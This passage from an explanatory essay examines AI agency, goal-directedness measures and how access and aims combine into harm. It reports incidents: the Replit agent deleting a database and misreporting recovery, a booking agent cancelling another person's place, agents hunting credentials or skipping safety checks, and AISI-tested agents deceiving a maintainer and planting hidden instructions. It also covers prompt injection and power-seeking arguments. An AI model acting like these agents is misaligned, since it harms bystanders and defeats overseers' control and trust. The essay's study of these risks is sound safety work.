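Only some of these verdicts come directly from the sources. Dennett discusses the thermostat and the chess computer, Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, and Jaeger discusses algorithms in general and language models in particular. The other verdicts apply each source's criteria to cases that source doesn't address.

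### The dispute over present systems

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack two kinds of agency. One is basic agency, the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, which bacteria have. It requires a system to interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction and change its behaviour through experience. Formosa and colleagues argue that AI systems fall short because they optimise objectives that others specified, rely on static data, do not learn from experience in real time and have no body through which to engage with the world.

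Autonomous agency is more demanding. An autonomous agent can generate and prioritise its own goals, has a decent range of worthwhile options, and can examine and revise its values. Those values must be its own, not the product of manipulation or oppression. To show that having a choice is not enough, Formosa and colleagues use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the system cannot critically revise.

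Functionalists would object especially to the first of these denials. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it leads to, whatever the system is made of. An aim is then a state that steers behaviour towards some outcome, no matter who put it there. Dennett holds a closely related position, which he illustrates with the improved thermostat. He adds senses and means of action until it is reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about heat, without ever requiring it to choose its own purpose. Formosa and colleagues invoke Dennett's intentional stance when they call the goal-directedness of AI "more apparent than real". But in *True Believers*, Dennett rejects the attempt to separate systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that people merely find it useful to treat as if they did.

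Functionalists have the stronger argument about basic agency. A system can have an aim that someone else gave it, just as a soldier ordered to take a hill has the aim of taking it. AI systems do not learn in real time in the sense that their models' parameters stay fixed, but an agent can still change its behaviour during a task in response to what it reads. The claim that agency requires a body depends on the biological view that functionalists reject, so repeating it will not persuade them.

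The reply is much weaker against the claim that such systems lack autonomous agency. A system can steer towards an outcome without reflecting on whether the outcome is worth having, and a model that writes a paragraph questioning its values hasn't thereby revised them. Such reflection matters for moral respect and responsibility, the main concerns of Formosa and colleagues. It matters less to the grower, because an agent can ruin a crop while pursuing an assigned aim it has never questioned. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether future systems could have basic agency, and even a limited form of moral agency, without being conscious.

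### Measuring how well a goal explains choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing uniformly among its options.

The observer needs a model of how an imperfect system would pursue the goal. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this gives

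*P*(option) = *e*^(*β* × *u*(option)) ÷ the sum of *e*^(*β* × *u*) over all the options

Here *u* is how well an option serves the goal, and *β* is how strongly the goal governs the choice. When *β* is zero, every option is equally likely. As *β* rises, the best option becomes almost certain. The observer uses the value of *β* that predicts the system's choices best, and for *N* options the score is

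average of log₂ *P*(chosen option) − log₂(1/*N*)

Suppose that on each cold night the greenhouse agent decides whether to open the heating valve, and opening it is the only choice that serves the goal of keeping the plants warm. A uniform guess gives each of the two options a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ = −1.

- If the agent always opens the valve, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.
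- If it opens the valve three times in four, the best prediction is ¾. The average is ¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ −0.81, so the score is about 0.19 bits.
- If it opens the valve half the time, assuming the goal is no better than guessing, and the score is 0.

One lapse in four therefore removes about four-fifths of the score. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are on a different scale. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in their units (about 0.28 bits), and one that always does scores 0.69 (1 bit).

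Doubling all the values of *u* doesn't change the score, because the best *β* halves. Scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options, for example, can give up to 10 bits. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. The score measures how far a goal accounts for a system's actions, so it complements empowerment, which measures how far those actions can determine what happens.

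Some of the results are odd. An agent that closes the valve on every cold night also scores 1 bit for keeping the plants warm, because you can predict its choices perfectly by assuming it does the opposite of what the goal requires. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance would fix this. A reliable thermostat gets the maximum score for holding a temperature, as it should on Dennett's view, even though it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

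When nobody knows what goal a system might have, an observer can test a set of candidate goals and find the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. Adding candidates can raise the best predictive score but never lower it, so the choice of set affects how goal-directed a system appears.

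Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples involve unreachable goals, such as finding cheese in a maze that has none. There, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other, so wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. Scoring goals that a system can't affect as zero largely answers these examples. Their example of two mice is harder to answer, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI agent that negotiates with people or other agents presents the same difficulty.

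Their most serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In the greenhouse, "keep the plants warm" and "keep the thermometer at 20°C" may lead to the same choices every night for a year, and would then get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That is true, but it does not make the choice between two goals arbitrary. A grower who moves the thermometer next to the boiler will soon learn which goal describes the agent better. However, the grower has to think of both descriptions first, and other descriptions are always possible.

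### Experiments with language models

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not be putting its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

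(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Each result is an average. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would measure several times and average the results. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. In an invented example, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average. If the simulated height is 17 cm and the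 model actually reaches 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. Each of its actions had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and there was a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would appear as a distraction. In the last task, the model also had to measure the blocks.

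Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. No model appeared fully goal-directed in the tasks that required measuring, although the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and built a poor tower anyway. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

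The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether models would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model, not just the task. In the two-block task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but fell far short of closing the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

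A low score does not necessarily mean that aims have little influence on a model. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. The method also assumes that a short test brings out a model's full ability. If a model tries harder in the larger task, its score will be too high. All the tasks use one simple setting involving blocks, and the scores cover only an older kind of model. The study leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often invented the results of their own actions.

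*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model handles intermediate goals. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, moved one step at a time through mazes that it could see in full. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew and gained more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a layout-specific habit such as heading right.

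Arghal and colleagues then added a locked door blocking the way to the goal, and a key to open it. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

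A wrong turn can come from a different goal or a mistaken idea of the maze, and counting moves can't distinguish the two. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct from the model's internal activity what it represented. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in text, its internal activity contained less information about the overall layout and more about the next move. These findings are evidence that the model used information about a goal to choose its moves. They don't settle whether it had an aim in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, which requires self-maintenance, because no pattern of activity would make the model maintain itself.

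### Where an aim comes from

An aim that directs an AI system can have four origins:

- A person assigns it, as when the grower asks for healthy tomatoes.
- The system adopts it as a step towards an assigned aim, as when it buys a spare pump to protect the tomatoes.
- The system acquires it in training, as when a model learns to keep its answers short.
- The system sets it for itself, and neither its instructions nor its training explains it.

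In tests by Everitt and colleagues, models pursued the aims assigned in their instructions, at least in the functional sense, though often with less than full effort. A prompt injection also assigns an aim, but one the grower would not have approved.

Fetching the key to open the door is a clear case of an aim that a system adopted as a step toward another. Arghal and colleagues told the model what keys and doors did, but it still had to fetch the key before heading for the goal. Any competent planning includes steps like this. They become a concern when the step is to gain more money, access or power, which would help with almost any aim.

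It is also uncontroversial that training can give a model lasting tendencies, since developers do this on purpose. A model that refuses a user's request because its developers trained it to avoid harm is acting on something other than the user's instructions. The dispute is over cases where training produces an aim that developers did not intend. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they stated in the instructions, but they cite earlier research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal from the one its developers intended. The experiment does not show whether the useless key is an example of this. The model could have learned from its training text that keys are worth having, or the explanation in its instructions could have drawn it to the key.

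Whether an AI system can set an aim for itself is the most disputed question. Jaeger says that no algorithm ever will, and Formosa and colleagues say that present systems can't. Neither Everitt and colleagues nor Arghal and colleagues tested for it. A convincing demonstration would have to show that the aim didn't come from the agent's instructions, anything it read during the task, or its training, and that it wasn't just a useful step towards an assigned aim. Training is the hardest to rule out, because a language model learns from so much human writing that almost any aim it might pursue has some precedent there.

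It would also be unreasonable to require that an aim have no outside cause, since human aims come from evolution and upbringing. Formosa and colleagues instead ask whether an agent can examine and revise its values, which is a standard people can meet. An aim can be self-originated without meeting that standard. If the greenhouse agent began setting money aside for a purpose of no use to anyone, the aim would count as self-originated whether it was an accidental product of training or a goal the agent had set for itself. The grower could discover that money was missing and still be unable to tell which it was.

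## How access and aims combine into harm

A grower who finds money missing has lost the same amount whether or not the agent had aims of its own. The agent could take only as much as the account allowed. The agent's aims matter more for what it does next, such as whether it looks for another way to pay after the grower changes the password. A system can have broad or narrow access and strong or weak aims of its own, which gives four combinations.

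| | Little agency | Much agency |
|---|---|---|
| Small capacity to act | A timer that switches on a lamp | AlphaGo, which can only place stones on a Go board |
| Large capacity to act | A router that sends orders to stock exchanges | An AI agent with an open account and control of the heating |

Both properties come in degrees, so the table holds only clear cases. The lamp timer can waste some electricity until somebody unplugs it, but the same timer moves down a row if somebody plugs a medical pump into it. AlphaGo plans many moves ahead, but the most it can do is win a game. A system that can only answer questions may belong in the same cell as AlphaGo. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis of how AI systems might take control from people, Carlsmith (2021) allows that such a system can still be an agent.

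### Knight Capital: large access, almost no agency

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated order router cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and SMARS alone handled at least one per cent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traced the fault to a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

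In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the flag, or on-off signal, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

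In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

It is hard to see an aim in the router's behaviour. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but the router never received that information and could not have used it without the counter. The router fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it kept doing the same thing when its actions stopped having their intended effect. A little more agency would have helped, since a system that aimed to fill 212 orders would have stopped once it had filled them.

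Knight's account for the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected the limit to the router, so it could not stop the orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff watched them grow on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

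In one of the first attempts at repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

### Replit: an agent that errs with broad access

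Replit's coding agent has far more agency than Knight's router. It takes a description of a program in ordinary language, then writes, runs and corrects the code. In July 2025 it deleted a production database (the live one a working service depends on) while Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that this erased records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

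Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. But the freeze existed only as an instruction, like a spending cap that exists only in a model's instructions, and the agent could still alter the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that the service offered no way to enforce a freeze. He reported that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted the complaint.

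Lemkin then read in the agent's output that he could not recover the data. He tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and it worked. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverses changes to the database. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and thrown the project away.

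When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the same model had just given a confident but false account of the rollback, and a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it is true. Most of the public detail also comes from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

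Most of Masad's remedies limited what the agent could access. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code. These changes work whatever caused the deletion, which is useful when nobody can establish the cause.

### Four reasons for one purchase

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model reviews the riskier actions of the company's programming agent in place of the user. It gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them can lead to harm through a single permission, such as the greenhouse agent's authority to spend up to €500 a month. The purchases in this table are invented.

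| Cause | Whose aim directs the purchase | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The grower's, taken further than the grower would approve | A €400 humidifier, because the air seems dry |
| Honest mistake | The grower's, combined with a false belief | Weedkiller that it has taken for fertiliser |
| Prompt injection | An outsider's | Heaters, because hidden text on a product page tells it to |
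| Misalignment | One that the system acquired and nobody intended | A small heater to stand beside the thermometer, which improves the reading and leaves the plants cold |

The bank sees four valid payments below the limit. Even the grower may need the agent's full record to tell them apart, and even that may not be enough. Replit's agent might have made an honest mistake about a database that looked empty, or been too quick to fix something during a freeze.

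Anthropic attributes several incidents in its internal log to overeagerness. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database. Overeagerness is hard to detect because the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving and contains nothing hostile. In honest mistakes, the agent often misjudges how far an action's effects will spread, for example by assuming a shared resource exists only for testing.

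In a prompt injection attack, the harmful aim and the access needed to carry it out belong to different parties. The person who plants the text has an aim but no password, card or connection to the valves. The greenhouse agent has all three but no aim of its own to buy heaters. Neither could cause the loss alone. An inspection of the model's own aims could find nothing wrong, and so could a search for strangers with access to the account. The attacker needs only a place to write where the agent will read, which is nearly free on the open web. A more capable agent may also be more useful to the attacker, because it can carry out longer and more difficult tasks.

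Anthropic's defence uses this division. One program scans the material that the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds a likely injection. A separate reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the actions that the agent requests. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer has no access to the file, but it can detect that the user never asked for passwords to be sent anywhere. Without the material that the agent read, however, the reviewer sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. For example, when the agent requests to cancel a certain job, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

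Anthropic stated that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, meaning an agent pursuing a goal of its own. It wrote this before July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. Anthropic's response to all four causes is to block the action. That is sensible as a last check, but what happens next depends on the cause. An agent that mistook weedkiller for fertiliser needs a correct label, whereas one that is pursuing the thermometer reading still has a reason to find another heater.

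### An expected-loss estimate

An organisation that gives an agent permission to spend can estimate what its errors will cost. Take another invented case, in which an American company runs a chain of greenhouses with one purchasing agent. The agent makes 10,000 purchases a year, and 0.1% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones before payment. The expected number that get through is

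10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 a year

If an agent is expected to make three bad purchases a year, a cap of $100 per purchase limits the expected loss to $300 a year. With the same error rate, a cap of $10,000 limits it to $30,000. To reduce the larger figure to $300 without lowering the cap, the company would have to make the agent a hundred times more accurate, which is a research problem. Lowering the cap takes a few minutes, but it also stops the agent from making large purchases that the company needs.

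The estimate is an average, and it describes a typical year only if the errors are independent of one another. Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a supplier changes its product codes and the agent gets 1,000 purchases wrong. The average is still 10 errors a year. If the reviewer catches 70% of them, 300 get through in the bad year, and with the $10,000 cap the loss could reach $3 million. That still averages $30,000 a year over the century, but losing $3 million in one year may bankrupt the company.

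The average loss rises if the reviewer misses the same errors that the agent makes. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated product codes as the agent might catch none of the 1,000 errors. The loss could then reach $10 million in the bad year, or an average of $100,000 a year, which is more than three times the original estimate. No one could have predicted this from the reviewer's 70% success rate on ordinary errors.

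Both kinds of correlation occur in practice. Knight's 4 million trades had one cause, so treating them as independent chances of error would have made the event look impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that many copies of one AI model need not produce independent outputs, and that systems built on the same model or data may share a weakness. A company that runs fifty purchasing agents on one model may therefore face something closer to one large risk than fifty small ones.

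Anthropic's figures suggest that a vague request can mislead both an agent and the model reviewing its actions. The reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the reviewer took this to cover overwriting the project's history.

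The $100 cap is the most dependable number in the estimate as long as the agent cannot get around it. If the cap blocks an order for a $900 pump, the agent might buy the pump as nine separate parts, or find a manager's card details in an old email. Anthropic's log records similar behavior by agents doing programming work. One began searching through files for other credentials after a login failed, and another responded to a failed safety check by rerunning the command with an option that skips the check. An agent need not be hostile to do this, because if it treats every obstacle as part of the task, it will sometimes treat a limit that way too.

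Such behaviour can make the expected loss much larger than calculated, even if it is rare. Suppose that in one of every hundred uncaught errors the agent gets round the $100 cap and loses $200,000. These errors alone add 3 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $6,000 to the expected annual loss, twenty times the $300 that the cap seemed to guarantee. The company also has no good way of knowing how often such errors occur, because a year of purchases below the cap is little evidence of how the agent behaves when the cap blocks what it is trying to do.

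A limit that automatically cut off Knight's router at $2 million would have worked, because the router would never have looked for another account. An engineer can calculate the worst case for a system with little agency from the access it has, but the calculation for a system with more agency must also include the access it might obtain.

### Carlsmith's conditions for a distinctive danger

Carlsmith extends this difference to systems far more capable than a purchasing agent, and argues that three properties together create a danger unlike that of other technology:

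- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

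Advanced capability makes an attempt to gain power worth worrying about, because a weak system would fail. Planning means that the system chooses actions for their results, so a useful result gives it a reason to act. Strategic awareness lets it recognise that gaining computing power or avoiding being switched off would be useful. Carlsmith classes AlphaGo as a planner without strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A language model does not meet the planning condition just by writing an excellent business plan on request, because it has not chosen the text to promote an objective of its own.

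Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness also requires a system to use its understanding when it makes its own plans. A current language model can explain at length what a company would gain from more computing power, but that alone would not be enough to meet the condition.

Carlsmith argues that a planner with the wrong objectives would have an incentive to acquire access, since power helps with almost any objective. The argument does not assume that the system starts with any particular access, and none of the three properties is the capacity to act. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or work against the people cleaning it up. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with greater skill than theirs. Systems that do not seek power can still do much harm, but that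 harm is easier to limit because they do not try to gain more power than they already have and will not resist when people step in.

Carlsmith turns this into a six-step argument. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties, and there are strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the systems in use then seek power on a scale that causes, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability, assuming the earlier steps held, and put the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% in 2022. These are one person's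 judgements about events with no close precedent, and Carlsmith calls them highly unstable.

The most disputed step is the one from having problematic objectives to seeking power on that scale. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that misalignment alone does not show that a system would seek such power.

Another objection is that severe harm does not require such an agent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could contribute to catastrophe without being hostile or intending harm. They assess a system by its capability, autonomy, access, persistence over time and strategic competence, but argue that a system can be dangerous without scoring highly on all five. A system with little autonomy can help a malicious user, one brief action can have lasting consequences, and broad access with poor oversight can give a limited model substantial influence. Knight's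 router, which had no strategic competence, supports their argument on a smaller scale.

The objection refutes the view that a system without aims is safe. It is weaker against Carlsmith, whose argument concerns one route to disaster and who accepts that there are others. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves insist that evidence of serious disruption is not evidence of a permanent catastrophe, because each further step needs its own explanation. Carlsmith explains one of those steps, why people might fail to stop the damage. Knight's staff were slow to stop it and for a while made it worse, but nothing in the router worked against them.

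People can also fail to stop a system that offers no resistance. Some actions finish before anyone can respond, and others cannot be undone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower possibility, in which institutions hand over one decision after another because the automated system does each job better. Each step may be reasonable, yet people could end up unable to challenge or replace the systems they depend on. They might choose not to switch off such a system because they would lose the services it provides. This is a possible answer to Carlsmith, who finds it hard to see why people would not correct a system that lets them.

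## When an agent extends its own access

A grower can choose an agent's access and its aim separately at the start, but the aim may later affect the access. An agent pursuing an aim may find that more money, another password or more running time would help, and it may be able to get some of these itself. What it can do then depends partly on how persistently it pursues the aim, and each piece of access it gains may help it gain more.

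Omohundro (2008) made a well-known earlier argument related to Carlsmith's claim that power helps with almost any objective. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he called drives. The aim itself can be harmless. A system that plays chess and one that plans a tomato crop both benefit from extra computing time, and neither can keep working after somebody switches it off. This is usually called instrumental convergence, which means that systems with different final aims have reason to take the same intermediate steps.

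Some aims give an agent no reason to seek more access. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. More access also has to be worth the trouble of getting it. An agent that can do its job on €500 a month gains little from a second account, and it could lose the first if the grower found out.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University blog, summarizes Omohundro's position as the view that a system's goals will always justify the means. That would be true of a system with one goal and nothing to weigh against it. But developers also train models to respect limits, and we can't predict from the argument how well that training will hold in a given model.

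### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

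Suppose the greenhouse agent can either let the grower switch it off or keep running and later choose between two crops.

```
start ─┬─ allow the switch-off ──── A: off
       └─ keep running ─┬────────── B: tomatoes
                        └────────── C: cucumbers
```

The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the highest value falls on B or C. In those four cases, an agent that cares only about where it ends up does best to keep running. If the lower branch led to nine outcomes instead of two, keeping running would be best for nine goals in ten. This is because more of the outcomes that could rank highest lie on that branch, and the calculation includes no wish to survive.

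The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the value of the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over possible goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then for *n* outcomes

average value of the best one = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

This is 1/2 for the branch that leads only to A and 2/3 for the branch that leads to B and C.

The general theorem doesn't need values drawn in this way. It starts with any reward function and shuffles its values among the states. If one branch offers at least everything the other does once the states are relabelled, it is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have this structure, because shutdown leads to one outcome and continued running leads to many. The version about final outcomes also needs a patient agent, because one that cares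 mainly about the next step may take a quick reward and give up its options.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample to the idea that optimal policies seek power by definition. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of random goals. This can happen when the more powerful state is a detour. The agent can still reach all three outcomes from there, but the other route gets to two of them sooner, so the agent has a reason to take the detour only when it prefers the third.

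The theorem is much weaker as a prediction about real AI agents. Trained models are not optimal policies. The ones that Everitt and colleagues tested often did not measure their blocks twice. Training also doesn't assign rewards at random, since developers choose what to reward and can reward an agent for stopping when told. A result about most possible rewards is therefore weak evidence of how an agent trained on chosen rewards will behave. But developers have limited control over a model, and they sometimes reward conduct they did not intend. So the theorem gives them a reason not to assume that an agent will be indifferent to access, but they have to look at what a particular agent does to find out whether it is.

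### Possible but not authorised

An agent can extend its access without any plan to gain power. It may only have to try something and find that it works.

An Australian man named Andrew was using an AI agent to book gym classes. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* dates the incident to 30 April 2026 and identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the booking of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. When Andrew asked it to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026).

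The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice about the case. The agent had also reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. ASD (2026) describes the cancellation as an unintended way of doing what the user requested, and one he had not explicitly approved.

Andrew's approval would not have been enough, because he could authorise the agent to use his own account, but only the gym or the other member could authorise it to cancel that member's place. The gym's server was the last system that could have blocked the request, and it carried it out. Like the Replit agent during the code freeze, the agent was able to act but did not have permission. Calling the action a test made no difference, because a test on a live booking system also changes the bookings.

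The aim was clearly Andrew's. The agent found a vulnerability while doing an ordinary errand, and the person who lost a place was not involved. One case is not enough to support Schneier's conclusion that AI systems will find and exploit any vulnerability.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the open internet while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

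The most serious incidents came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. An agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to strangers and left hidden instructions for AI tools belonging to other people or companies to pick up. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

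Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave like this, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set. This explanation fits some of the runs, where a set-up error meant that the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task's scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well.

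The agents reached outsiders through access AISI had given them, without breaking out of their test environment. AISI had never stated what they were permitted to do with that access. It also doesn't know when, if ever, the agents understood that their targets were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. An agent that took the maintainer for part of the simulation would have made a bad mistake about where the test ended, but that wouldn't show it was willing to deceive a real person.

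A second testing organisation reported similar conduct on the same day. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the two organisations had found cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents started with much less access. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Most were supposed to work alone and without the internet, although they could fetch software from a store inside OpenAI's network.

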